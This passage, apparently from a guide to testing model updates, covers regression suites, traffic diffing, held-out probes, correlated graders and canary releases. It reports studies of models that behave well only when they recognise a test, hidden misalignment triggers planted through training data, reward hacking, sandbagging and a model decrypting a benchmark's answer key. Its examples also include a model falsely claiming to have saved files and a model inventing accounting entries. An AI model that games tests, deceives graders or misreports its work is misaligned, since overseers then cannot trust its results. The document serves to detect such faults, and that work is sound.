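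Recognition of tests was already rising before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that, during the stage that taught o3 to solve hard problems, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training used no alignment scenarios. A difference in probe results between two versions of a model can therefore combine a change in behaviour with a change in how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

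OpenAI also compared a late version from that stage with the released o3, which had further training, including safety training. The table shows how often each version misbehaved and how often it showed "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone outside the scenario will grade or monitor it.

| Scenario | Misbehaviour, before and after | Metagaming, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation to falsify safety logs | 95.2% → 0.7% | 54.9% → 2.7% |
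| High test scores would block the model's release | 1.7% → 10.8% | 23.5% → 54.5% |

Misbehaviour became about six times as common in the other scenario, which checks whether the model fails on purpose. A team that used only the log scenario would have missed this and thought the training a great success. The log result is itself ambiguous, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about graders.

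### Safety training that worked only in chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the cheating generalised to misalignment on six evaluations, including ones for sabotage and pretending to be aligned.

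The researchers then gave the model more safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. *Conditional misalignment* reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on tests in which the model worked as an agent. New chat questions would not have revealed this, even if the team had kept them out of the training data, because the model had learned to behave well whenever the format was chat.

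The grader also has to score the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In 40% to 80% of the model's misaligned responses, misaligned reasoning led to an acceptable final answer, so a probe that scored only the answers would have passed all of these.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't come to see itself as dishonest. This cut the spread of misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

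### Probes that resemble the training data

The hidden behaviours in *Conditional misalignment* appear when a prompt is more like the training data, whereas the failures described so far appeared when a probe was less like it.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. It also behaved normally when a user who was bored on a road trip asked for ideas, but when the user was on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

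The effect was stronger in GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good chat. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code template, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.4% without the prompt. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing them in, reduced misalignment far more. But 0.41% of answers were still misaligned under the code prompt, about ten times the rate on standard questions.

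These results also weaken a reassuring control from the original work on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on insecure code for a computer security class seemed to stay well behaved. After the same training, GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

Some triggers are much harder to guess. The researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to suppress a Hitler persona hidden in the training data. The persona mostly disappeared when the models had no system prompt, but it came back in some of them when a system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

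A developer checking its own update has an advantage over an outside tester because it knows what it trained on. For the drug warning, the team can list surface features of the 40 repaired conversations, such as their length, format and the medicines they mention, then write new scenarios that share some of those features but call for a different response. For example, the same medicines might appear in a short story, where a warning would be out of place.

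Other findings also suggest testing near the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the further a prompt lay from the harmful training examples, as measured inside the original model, the less the training affected the response. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found damage in the subject developers were trying to improve. A small Llama model trained on good answers about privacy gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of a set of privacy questions. Because such damage is local, general alignment tests may miss it.

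A team therefore needs probes both close to the training data and far from it, and needs to run them under every setting customers can choose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes training Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with a varying share of harmful examples. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share rose. A model tested only with reasoning on would have passed, then behaved noticeably differently for customers who turned reasoning off to save money.

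### A probe is still somebody's guess

Keeping a probe secret doesn't help if it tests the wrong thing. The team behind the drug warning might write 200 good scenarios about medicines and never notice that the retrained model has become rude to carers. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first problem with their own approach, because their agents work by improving scores and no score measures those failures.

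An average across probes can hide damage, as it can in a regression suite. The study of medical advice began with a broad set of probes covering seven dispositions. The overall score did not change, but two dispositions, seeking more resources and accepting human oversight, changed clearly.

After noticing those two shifts, the author wrote new questions for both before measuring them properly. This was right because the author had chosen what to study partly from the original questions, and the two dispositions may have stood out partly by chance.

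### How repeated use wears out a probe

Chance matters more each time a team uses a probe to make a choice. Imagine 20 candidates that are all equally good, each with an 80% chance of passing any given item. The team runs each on a probe of 100 items. The standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

or 4 points. The best of 20 such scores is typically about 1.87 standard errors above the average, so the winner will score about

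$$80+1.87\times 4\approx 87\%.$$

If the baseline also passes 80% of the time, the team will think it has gained 7 points when it has gained nothing. The winner will score about 80% on a fresh probe, which may look like a sudden decline.

Using more items reduces this overestimate. With 1,000 items, the best-scoring of 20 candidates would exceed its true rate by only about 2.4 points. Trying more candidates increases the overestimate. With 150 candidates on the 100-item probe, the winner would score around 90%.

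Choosing by score is still reasonable, because if some candidates really are better, the winner is more likely to be one of them. But reporting the winning score as a measurement is a mistake. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents' best result on the visible benchmarks is too high because it was the highest of about 150. In 26 of the 39 cheating cases, an agent exploited this effect by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

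The researchers compared the leading methods on the held-out benchmark and took the best one forward. Because they had used the benchmark to choose a method, it had become a validation set, and they needed a separate final test. They used Petri, the auditing agent that makes up new scenarios, and did not use its results to make any choices.

Audits with Petri also showed that further progress on a familiar test can stop being useful. The researchers ranked methods for reducing deception by their scores on the visible benchmarks, then audited a few from different parts of the ranking. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. Almost all of the improvement in the audit scores had come by the middle of the ranking. However, the researchers audited only four methods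 for each of two faults, and the small models may have had little room left to improve.

A probe can stop testing generalisation even if nobody trains on it or uses it to choose between candidates. If, for example, a candidate fails the carer's timetable item, a developer might read the response and add some examples about timetables, after which the next candidate passes. The developer has done nothing wrong, but the item now measures whether the repair worked on a known case, so it belongs in the regression suite.

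Developers turn misbehaviour that they catch into new tests and then train until the model passes. OpenAI warns that this process may keep rewarding a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, because the developers never see what it does when it thinks it is alone.

### What it means when a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues, who developed the replay method, also used GPT-5.2 to measure how recognisable different tests are. A fresh copy of the model classified each transcript as real use or a test. Separate monitors checked the original model's reasoning for mentions of an alignment test and for metagaming. The table shows some of the results.

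| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 correctly classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

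These figures show how well GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked to look for one, but not whether it noticed the test while writing its reply or whether noticing would have changed the reply. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate, and that each needs its own evidence.

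A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues examined six open models and found internal signals in each that helped distinguish test prompts from real ones. But when the models took an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The signals also barely helped predict which responses would mention a test. If a team searches a model's reasoning for the word "test" and finds nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

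Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Heidari and colleagues review a study in which open reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested, and another in which mentioning it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In a third, researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer, though they never mentioned being tested.

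*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This fits the idea that it had behaved well because it suspected a test, but suppressing suspicion might also make a model more gullible in general.

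In the study of harmful medical advice, the probes that looked most like tests still revealed the change in behaviour as well as the others did. A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse rather than better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), most of the models considered, in more than half of their runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated.

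How much of o3's improvement could recognition explain? Suppose the anti-scheming training taught o3 only to spot tests, and that it always behaved well when it spotted one. To bring covert actions down from 13% to 0.4%, it would have to start spotting about

$$1-\frac{0.4}{13}\approx 97\%$$

of the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. GPT-5.2 mentioned a test in only 27% of scheming scenarios, which is far too few, but it could identify nearly all of them when asked. So counting mentions can't rule out this explanation. It still seems unlikely to be the whole story, because OpenAI found that earlier versions of o3 often reasoned about graders and misbehaved anyway.

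The uncertainty can stop an assessment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Declining may frustrate a developer close to a release, but it is better than reporting a pass that nobody can interpret.

### Keeping probes useful

Held-out probes become less informative as they are reused. The simplest remedy is to replace some of the scenarios regularly and to run the baseline on the new ones too, in case they are harder or easier than the ones they replace.

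Saving scenarios for later makes each test less precise. A team with 300 scenarios can use them all at once, with a standard error of about 2.3 points at an 80% pass rate. Or it can split them into three sets of 100 and use a new one for each release, which raises the standard error to 4 points. For a failure that would seriously hurt someone, the team should probably write more scenarios so that it doesn't have to choose between precision and saving some for later.

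An outside assessor can keep the probe private and return only the result. This stops developers from writing training data to match the probe, but repeated use still makes its results less reliable. A company that submits 20 equally good candidates and releases the one with the highest score will get the same misleading 87%, so the assessor should limit the number of attempts. If a candidate fails, the developer will reasonably want to see the conversations to fix the problem, and the assessor will have to replace any it shares.

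Secrecy also matters because capable models can look for the answers themselves. Heidari and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 working through 1,266 problems from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. On two of them, after its searches had failed, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It tried this 16 more times without success.

Making a probe realistic is harder than keeping it secret. Removing the exam questions and the telltale filenames is a good start. A team can also take a real conversation, with permission and with personal details removed, and change only what the probe needs. For example, if a user asked for help tidying a medicine timetable, the team might add a second medicine to it. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe would be much harder to spot than one written from scratch, though an unusual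 addition might reveal that it is a test.

The team should then check whether a model can tell the probe from real use. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports how realistic 100 people found its alignment scenarios. Such ratings help remove unrealistic scenarios, but people and models may notice different clues. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) instead compares its scenarios with records of the UK AI Security Institute's own staff using Claude Code.

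The institute distinguishes clues in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from clues in the task itself. Better simulation can remove clues in the environment. But many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that nobody yet gives to a model, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test even if the details are convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. For example, it is believable that a hospital would ask a chatbot to tidy up a medication timetable, but not that it would give the chatbot sole control of every patient's drugs, even if the patient records look real.

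## The four side by side, failure by failure

Even a lifelike probe covers only the situations its writers chose, and the other three tests have gaps too. The table compares all four. Its last row covers a fault the update didn't cause but that a developer would still want to find before release.

| Failure | Target eval | Regression suite | Paired traffic diffing | Held-out probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
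| The intended change did not happen | Catches | Misses: does not test the target | Catches if users often make such requests | Catches if a scenario covers the target |
| The change works only on the test's wording | Catches if its prompts vary enough | Misses: does not test the target | Catches if the sample includes other wordings | Catches if a scenario makes the request in new words |
| A known ability gets worse | Misses: tests only the target | Catches if the drop exceeds the noise | Catches if users often need the ability | Catches if enough scenarios need the ability |
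| An ability fails in some cases while the average holds | Misses: tests only the target | Catches if the team compares item by item | Catches if those cases are common in traffic | Misses: too few scenarios |
| A new habit appears in ordinary use | Misses: scores something else | Misses: no rule scores it | Catches if the habit is frequent enough | Misses: nobody thought of it |
| A new habit appears only in situations that traffic lacks | Misses: no such prompts | Misses: no such items | Misses: no such conversations | Catches if someone guesses the situation |
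| Misbehaviour is rare, say 1 in 100,000 replies | Misses: too few prompts | Misses: too few items | Catches if the sample is very large | Catches if the scenarios make its trigger common |
| The model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Misses: easy to recognise | Misses: easy to recognise | Catches if the replay passes for real use | Catches if the scenario passes for real use |
| The baseline already has the fault | Catches if the fault is the target | Catches if there is a fixed pass mark | Misses: both replies show it | Catches if there is a fixed standard |

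Paired traffic diffing can miss a common fault if both models have it. In figures from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 256 of every 100,000 live replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 259. Comparing the two models would have shown almost no difference, although a person who sent ten messages a day to either would meet the problem about every five or six weeks. To find such a fault, a developer has to grade the candidate's replies separately and compare the fault rate with a fixed limit.

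Traffic diffing is also bad at detecting a small loss in a rare skill. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 involves balancing a chemical equation, and an update lowers the success rate from 90% to 85%. A replay of 100,000 conversations will contain about 20 equations, so the team should expect one extra failure. A regression suite with 500 equations might show 40 losses and 15 gains, which gives a z of 3.4 on McNemar's test and is very unlikely to be chance.

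A small set of held-out probes can catch misbehaviour that is rare in traffic. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 10% of conversations about mixing pesticides, and one conversation in 10,000 is about that. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, so a team would have to replay about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Thirty probes about mixing pesticides would give about the same chance, but only if someone thought to test that topic.

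There is some direct evidence that different tests find different faults in the same update. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compares two ways of testing upgrades to AI systems that control robots: a sandbox, which is an isolated test environment, and shadow deployment, in which the new version receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. On average, the sandbox found 48 regressions per run, and shadow deployment found another 25. Eight of those 25 were of a type the sandbox never caught, in which the system became unstable when it retried a failed action. The proportions may be quite different for chatbots.

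### An update to reduce needless refusals

Suppose a chat model refuses too many harmless requests, such as questions about how to kill a process in Linux or which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. A team trains it on helpful answers to questions like these, then runs all four tests. The numbers below are invented.

The target eval has 500 harmless prompts that sound alarming. The baseline refuses 90 of them, or 18%, and the candidate refuses 20, or 4%. If the candidate answers 75 prompts that the baseline refused, and refuses five that the baseline answered, the 14-point improvement is more than eight times its standard error, so the training has clearly reduced these refusals.

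But a model that never refused anything would score even better. Anthropic faced a similar problem when testing Claude's use of web search. Testing only questions that need a search can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic also tested questions that Claude should answer from memory. The team here adds 500 requests that the model should refuse, such as how to poison a neighbour's dog. The candidate refuses these as often as the baseline did.

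The regression suite has 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are maths questions. The candidate loses 60 maths questions that the baseline got right and gains 30 that it got wrong, a drop of 3 points. McNemar's test gives

$$z=\frac{60-30}{\sqrt{60+30}}\approx 3.2.$$

A loss this lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tries, so the team investigates. The overall score falls by just 0.3 points because maths is a tenth of the suite. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports the same pattern from an exploratory study of several model versions, in which tests aimed at particular risks found regressions that overall scores missed.

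With only 200 maths questions, the same rates would give 12 losses and 6 gains, and a z of 1.4. Chance would produce a result like that about 12% of the time, so the team would probably dismiss it as noise. Kübler and colleagues give a formula that a team can use to check the size of its suite in advance. The chance of detecting a true loss is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{\frac{N}{p}}-1.645\right),$$

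where $N$ is the number of items, $p$ the share that flip in either direction, $\delta$ the true loss, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The 1.645 is the threshold for a 5% rate of false alarms. With $p$ at 9% and $\delta$ at 3 points, the chance is 94% for 1,000 items and 41% for 200. The smaller suite is therefore more likely to miss the damage than to catch it.

The candidate has also started telling some users that it has saved a file when it has no means of saving one. Perhaps the training made it less willing to admit that it can't do something. The suite misses this because all of its file tasks provide a working tool for saving. The false claim occurs once in 2,000 replies, so 20,000 replayed pairs will contain about ten instances. A person who read 200 pairs would have only about a 10% chance of meeting one:

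$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{200}\approx 9.5\%.$$

If the audit needs ten cases to recognise a pattern, a sample expected to contain ten on average will contain at least ten only 54% of the time. Doubling the sample to 40,000 pairs raises that to 99.5%.

A broad grader could easily miss the new claim. If the baseline falsely claims to have completed tasks at GPT-5.2's live rate, 20,000 of its replies will contain about 51 such claims, and the same number of the candidate's will contain about 61. A gap of ten between totals of that size often arises by chance. But if none of the baseline's false claims concern saved files, a description that mentions files will fit ten of the candidate's replies and none of the baseline's. If the two models were equally likely to make this claim, all ten cases would come from the candidate only about once in 1,000 tries.

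Next, the company wants to use the candidate in a bookkeeping product, where the model will run tools by itself. Its current users only chat, so no amount of their traffic shows how the model keeps books. In 10% of these tasks, the candidate takes a shortcut: when two accounts disagree, it invents an entry to make them match. The chance that at least one of 50 held-out bookkeeping scenarios reveals this is

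$$1-0.9^{50}\approx 99.5\%.$$

The team should expect about five cases. Five out of 50 is enough to show that the problem exists, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 22%. The calculation also assumes 50 distinct scenarios. If they are ten variations on each of five situations, the chance of seeing at least one case could fall to 41%.

Finally, the candidate has a dangerous fault that appears once in 10 million replies. The four tests together have about a 0.3% chance of triggering it, so they almost certainly miss it. If the service produces 10 million replies a day, the fault will appear about once a day after release.

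### Why four passes are not four independent assurances

Suppose the team repairs the faults it found and the new candidate passes all four tests. It would be natural to multiply the chances of a miss. If each test misses 20% of the faults that matter, all four together would miss

$$0.2^4=0.0016,$$

or one fault in 625. But this is right only if the tests miss faults independently.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example. If ten safety measures each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and the last nine add nothing. The example is about methods for making AI safe, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of model updates.

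Most sets of tests are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that a share $c$ of faults escapes every test for a common reason, and that each test independently misses a share $m$ of the rest. Then

$$P(\text{all four miss})=c+(1-c)\,m^4.$$

The next table adjusts $m$ so that each test, taken alone, still misses 20% of faults.

| Faults that escape every test for a shared reason | Faults that all four tests miss |
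|---|---|
| None | 0.16%, or 1 in 625 |
| 5% | 5.1%, or 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 10.0%, or 1 in 10 |
| 20% | 20%, or 1 in 5 |

If all four tests miss one fault in 20 for a shared reason, a joint miss is about 32 times as likely as it would be if their misses were independent. The team would not notice this from the tests' separate records, because each test still catches 80% of faults.

Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps. If 10% of faults escape all four tests for a shared reason, a fifth test with the same weakness still leaves about 10% undetected. A poor test that misses half of all faults, but for unrelated reasons, would cut that to 5%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safety method if it tends to fail in different circumstances from the others.

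A shared grader is a likely reason for several methods to miss the same failure. One language model might grade the target eval, the replayed conversations and the probes. If it accepts any confident statement that a task is finished, it will accept the false claim about the saved file wherever that claim appears.

Asking several models and taking a vote helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made by giving each of five open-weight models two different prompts. The average correlation between the judges' errors was $\bar\rho=0.206$, so the number of independent judges they were worth was about

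$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.206}\approx 3.5.$$

Stronger judges were more accurate but even less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, chose the better of two responses about 92% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, but theirs was right only 93% of the time. On a safety dataset, their vote was right 68% of the time, below the judges' average of 71%.

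The evidence is mixed on whether using graders from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, while Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between companies as within one. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight graders to six strong ones, the effective number of independent graders rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

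Changing the type of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined two cheaper, faster models built for scoring and found that they tended to err where ordinary language models do. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters whose scores were treated as correct.

A check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion is safer. For the saved file, a few lines of code can search the conversation record for a save command. Where no such rule is possible, Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that the judges share. A team could have people label a few hundred replies for this set, and should include some that all its graders passed.

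Tests can also share a source of prompts. The team might write its target eval from user complaints, build its suite from bug reports, replay recent chats and edit a few others to make probes. All the prompts then come from people who already use the product and allow the company to use their data. If the company leaves out conversations with attached files, as Williams and colleagues did, every test could miss a fault in reading attachments.

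The software that runs the tests can also be a shared cause of failure. In some of Anthropic's internal evals, Claude did better on some tasks by reading the git history (the record of changes to the code) left by earlier trials. If a regression suite and a set of probes run on the same machines, and files from earlier trials remain there, a candidate may pass both by copying old answers.

A model that recognises tests could pass the target eval, the suite and the probes just because it knows it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly thoughts about graders influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was 72.7 in tests for reward hacking, 0.08 in real use and 0.05 in replayed conversations. Replay is therefore the best protection against this weakness. But there are no bookkeeping conversations to replay, so replay can't catch the bookkeeping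 shortcut, and a model that recognised the bookkeeping probes could pass all four tests.

Different checks have missed the same fault in practice. Offline evaluations and user ratings both missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and automated tests, code reviews and staff use all missed the Claude Code bug in idle sessions. Anthropic later reran its automated code review on the changes that caused the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't, so a better-informed reviewer might have caught what the other checks missed.

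### What each test costs, and when to run it

To compare costs, assume that the team pays 2 cents to generate and grade each reply and $2 for each bookkeeping task, and that it runs every test on both models. The times are rough guesses.

| Test | Cost per candidate | Time to a result | Data needed | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target eval, 1,000 prompts | $40 | Minutes | Prompts the team can write itself | The grader rejects a good answer |
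| Regression suite, 10,000 items | $400 | Hours | Benchmarks and old bug reports | One of many categories drops by chance |
| Traffic diffing, 20,000 pairs | $800 | A day or more, with review | Recent private conversations | A real difference that does no harm |
| Held-out probes, 50 tasks | $200 | Hours, after days of writing | Unused scenarios | An unrealistic scenario causes odd behaviour |

These costs leave out people's time, which may matter more. Probes are cheap to run, but if each scenario takes an hour to write, writing 50 takes more than a working week. A regression suite needs steady maintenance. Pope and colleagues think their method of describing differences suits audits better than real-time monitoring, because its cost grows with the number of descriptions it tests.

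Each additional test can also delay a harmless update. If each of the four tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, a team that blocks a release after any alarm will block nearly one harmless update in five. It is usually better to investigate an alarm before deciding whether to block the release, and to schedule time for that in advance.

Data access can limit which tests are possible. A new product has no traffic to replay. A company that builds on another firm's model has its own conversations but may lose access to the old model. *Test Before You Deploy* points out that providers can change a hosted model without changing its version number. Such a company should save the old model's replies to a fixed set of prompts while it still can.

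For most updates, it makes sense to start with the cheapest and quickest test and save the probes until last. A team runs the target eval on every training attempt and drops those that fail. It runs the regression suite on the rest, then compares the best one or two with the baseline on real traffic. It uses the held-out probes only on the candidate it intends to release, so that their results don't influence earlier choices.

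Say the team trains 20 candidates. Running everything on all of them would cost $28,800. If eight pass the target eval, two of those pass the regression suite, and one goes on to the probes, the total is

$$20\times 40+8\times 400+2\times 800+200=5{,}800$$

dollars, about a fifth as much.

A team that follows this order may not discover the bookkeeping shortcut until the end, and may then have to start training again. When an update gives the model a new ability, the team should therefore test that ability early with one set of scenarios and keep another set unseen for the final check. Old traffic is of little use in that case, so the traffic comparison can wait.

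A repaired model is also a new candidate, so the team has to run the target eval and the other tests again, with new probes if the old ones influenced the repair. For example, if the team adds maths problems to the training data to recover the lost 3 points, the needless refusals may return.

### Turning a difference into a regression test

When the traffic comparison reveals the false claim about saved files, the team should first find out how often each conversation produces it. The team reruns the ten conversations in which the claim appeared, ten times each on each model. If the claim appears in 60 of the candidate's 100 replies and none of the baseline's, these conversations will make sensitive tests. If it appears in only two of the candidate's replies, the original cases were mostly chance, and the team needs many more conversations to measure the rate.

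The team then removes personal details and writes a rule for passing. A reply fails if it says the model has saved a file when the record contains no successful save command. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a response. It also recommends writing a reference solution, an answer that passes every grader, to prove that the test isn't broken. Here the reference solution might say that the model can't save files and offer the text for the user to copy.

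The new tests also need cases where the model has a working tool and should use it. Otherwise, the next round of training might teach the model to say it can never save a file. The team should also vary the wording and the type of document.

It then runs the new tests on the baseline, the faulty candidate and the repaired one. The faulty candidate should fail, which confirms that the tests detect the problem. Once the repaired candidate passes reliably, the tests go into the regression suite to catch the same fault in later updates. New probes for the repair could cover claims to have sent an email or booked a table.

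A false claim about saving is clearly a fault, but many of the differences that traffic diffing finds are matters of taste. If the candidate uses more tables, the team should decide whether it wants them before writing a test that forbids them, because a regression suite that treats every old habit as correct will eventually block improvements.

### Staged rollout and user reports

After the last test, the developer can release the update to a small share of users. Software engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the basic arithmetic. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, it adds failures to

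$$0.05\times 0.20=1\%$$

of all requests. The developer can reverse the change before it affects everyone else.

A shadow deployment can come before this. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), the candidate answers live messages in the background while users see only the old model's replies. This resembles a traffic replay but uses live messages, so it includes requests prompted by that day's news. Because users don't see the new replies, only a canary shows how they react to them.

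*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24 to 48 hours while watching speed, errors and user feedback. Suppose the traffic comparison had missed the false claims about saved files, and the service produces 10 million replies a day. Over 48 hours, a release to 5% of traffic would expose users to about 500 false claims, compared with 10,000 in a full release.

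The team might still miss the problem. A polite false claim takes no longer to generate than a true answer and triggers no error message. If one affected user in 50 complained, the canary would produce about ten complaints, mixed in with the usual ones. User ratings might even rise because the model refuses fewer requests. The team should therefore run its graders on the canary's conversations as well as watching the usual measures.

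Google advises choosing no more than about a dozen measures, starting with the best indicators of problems users would notice. It also recommends comparing canary users with users on the old version over the same period, because a comparison with last week may pick up the effect of a school holiday instead of the update. Running one canary at a time makes it easier to identify what caused a difference, which was confusing when changes to Claude Code overlapped.

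This advice comes from ordinary software, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there is little formal research on how well it applies to releasing new models when the data is changing. Two days is probably enough to detect slow or broken replies, but far too short to show whether users become dependent on a model over several months. A small group of volunteers also may not resemble everyone else.

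A canary limits harm only if the developer can undo the change quickly. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends recording the whole configuration, including the model's dependencies. A team that restores the old model but leaves the new system prompt in place may create a combination it has never tested.

User reports continue after the rollout is complete. Anthropic says they surface unexpected problems and supply real examples, but are sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe faults. Users also rarely explain what caused a problem. Still, Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix the faults in the Claude Code investigation.

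Users can report only the faults they notice. A user will eventually discover that a file the model claimed to save doesn't exist, but may never learn that it invented an entry in the accounts. The developer can find some of the faults that users miss by rerunning its graders on real conversations after release, as Williams and colleagues do to check their forecasts. It can also read a random sample of conversations that nobody complained about.

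The fault that appears once in 10 million replies now occurs about once a day. If one affected user in 50 reports it, the first report will take about seven weeks on average. That is too long to wait for a fault that could seriously hurt someone, so the developer needs adversarial testing before release and safeguards that limit the harm a bad reply can do.
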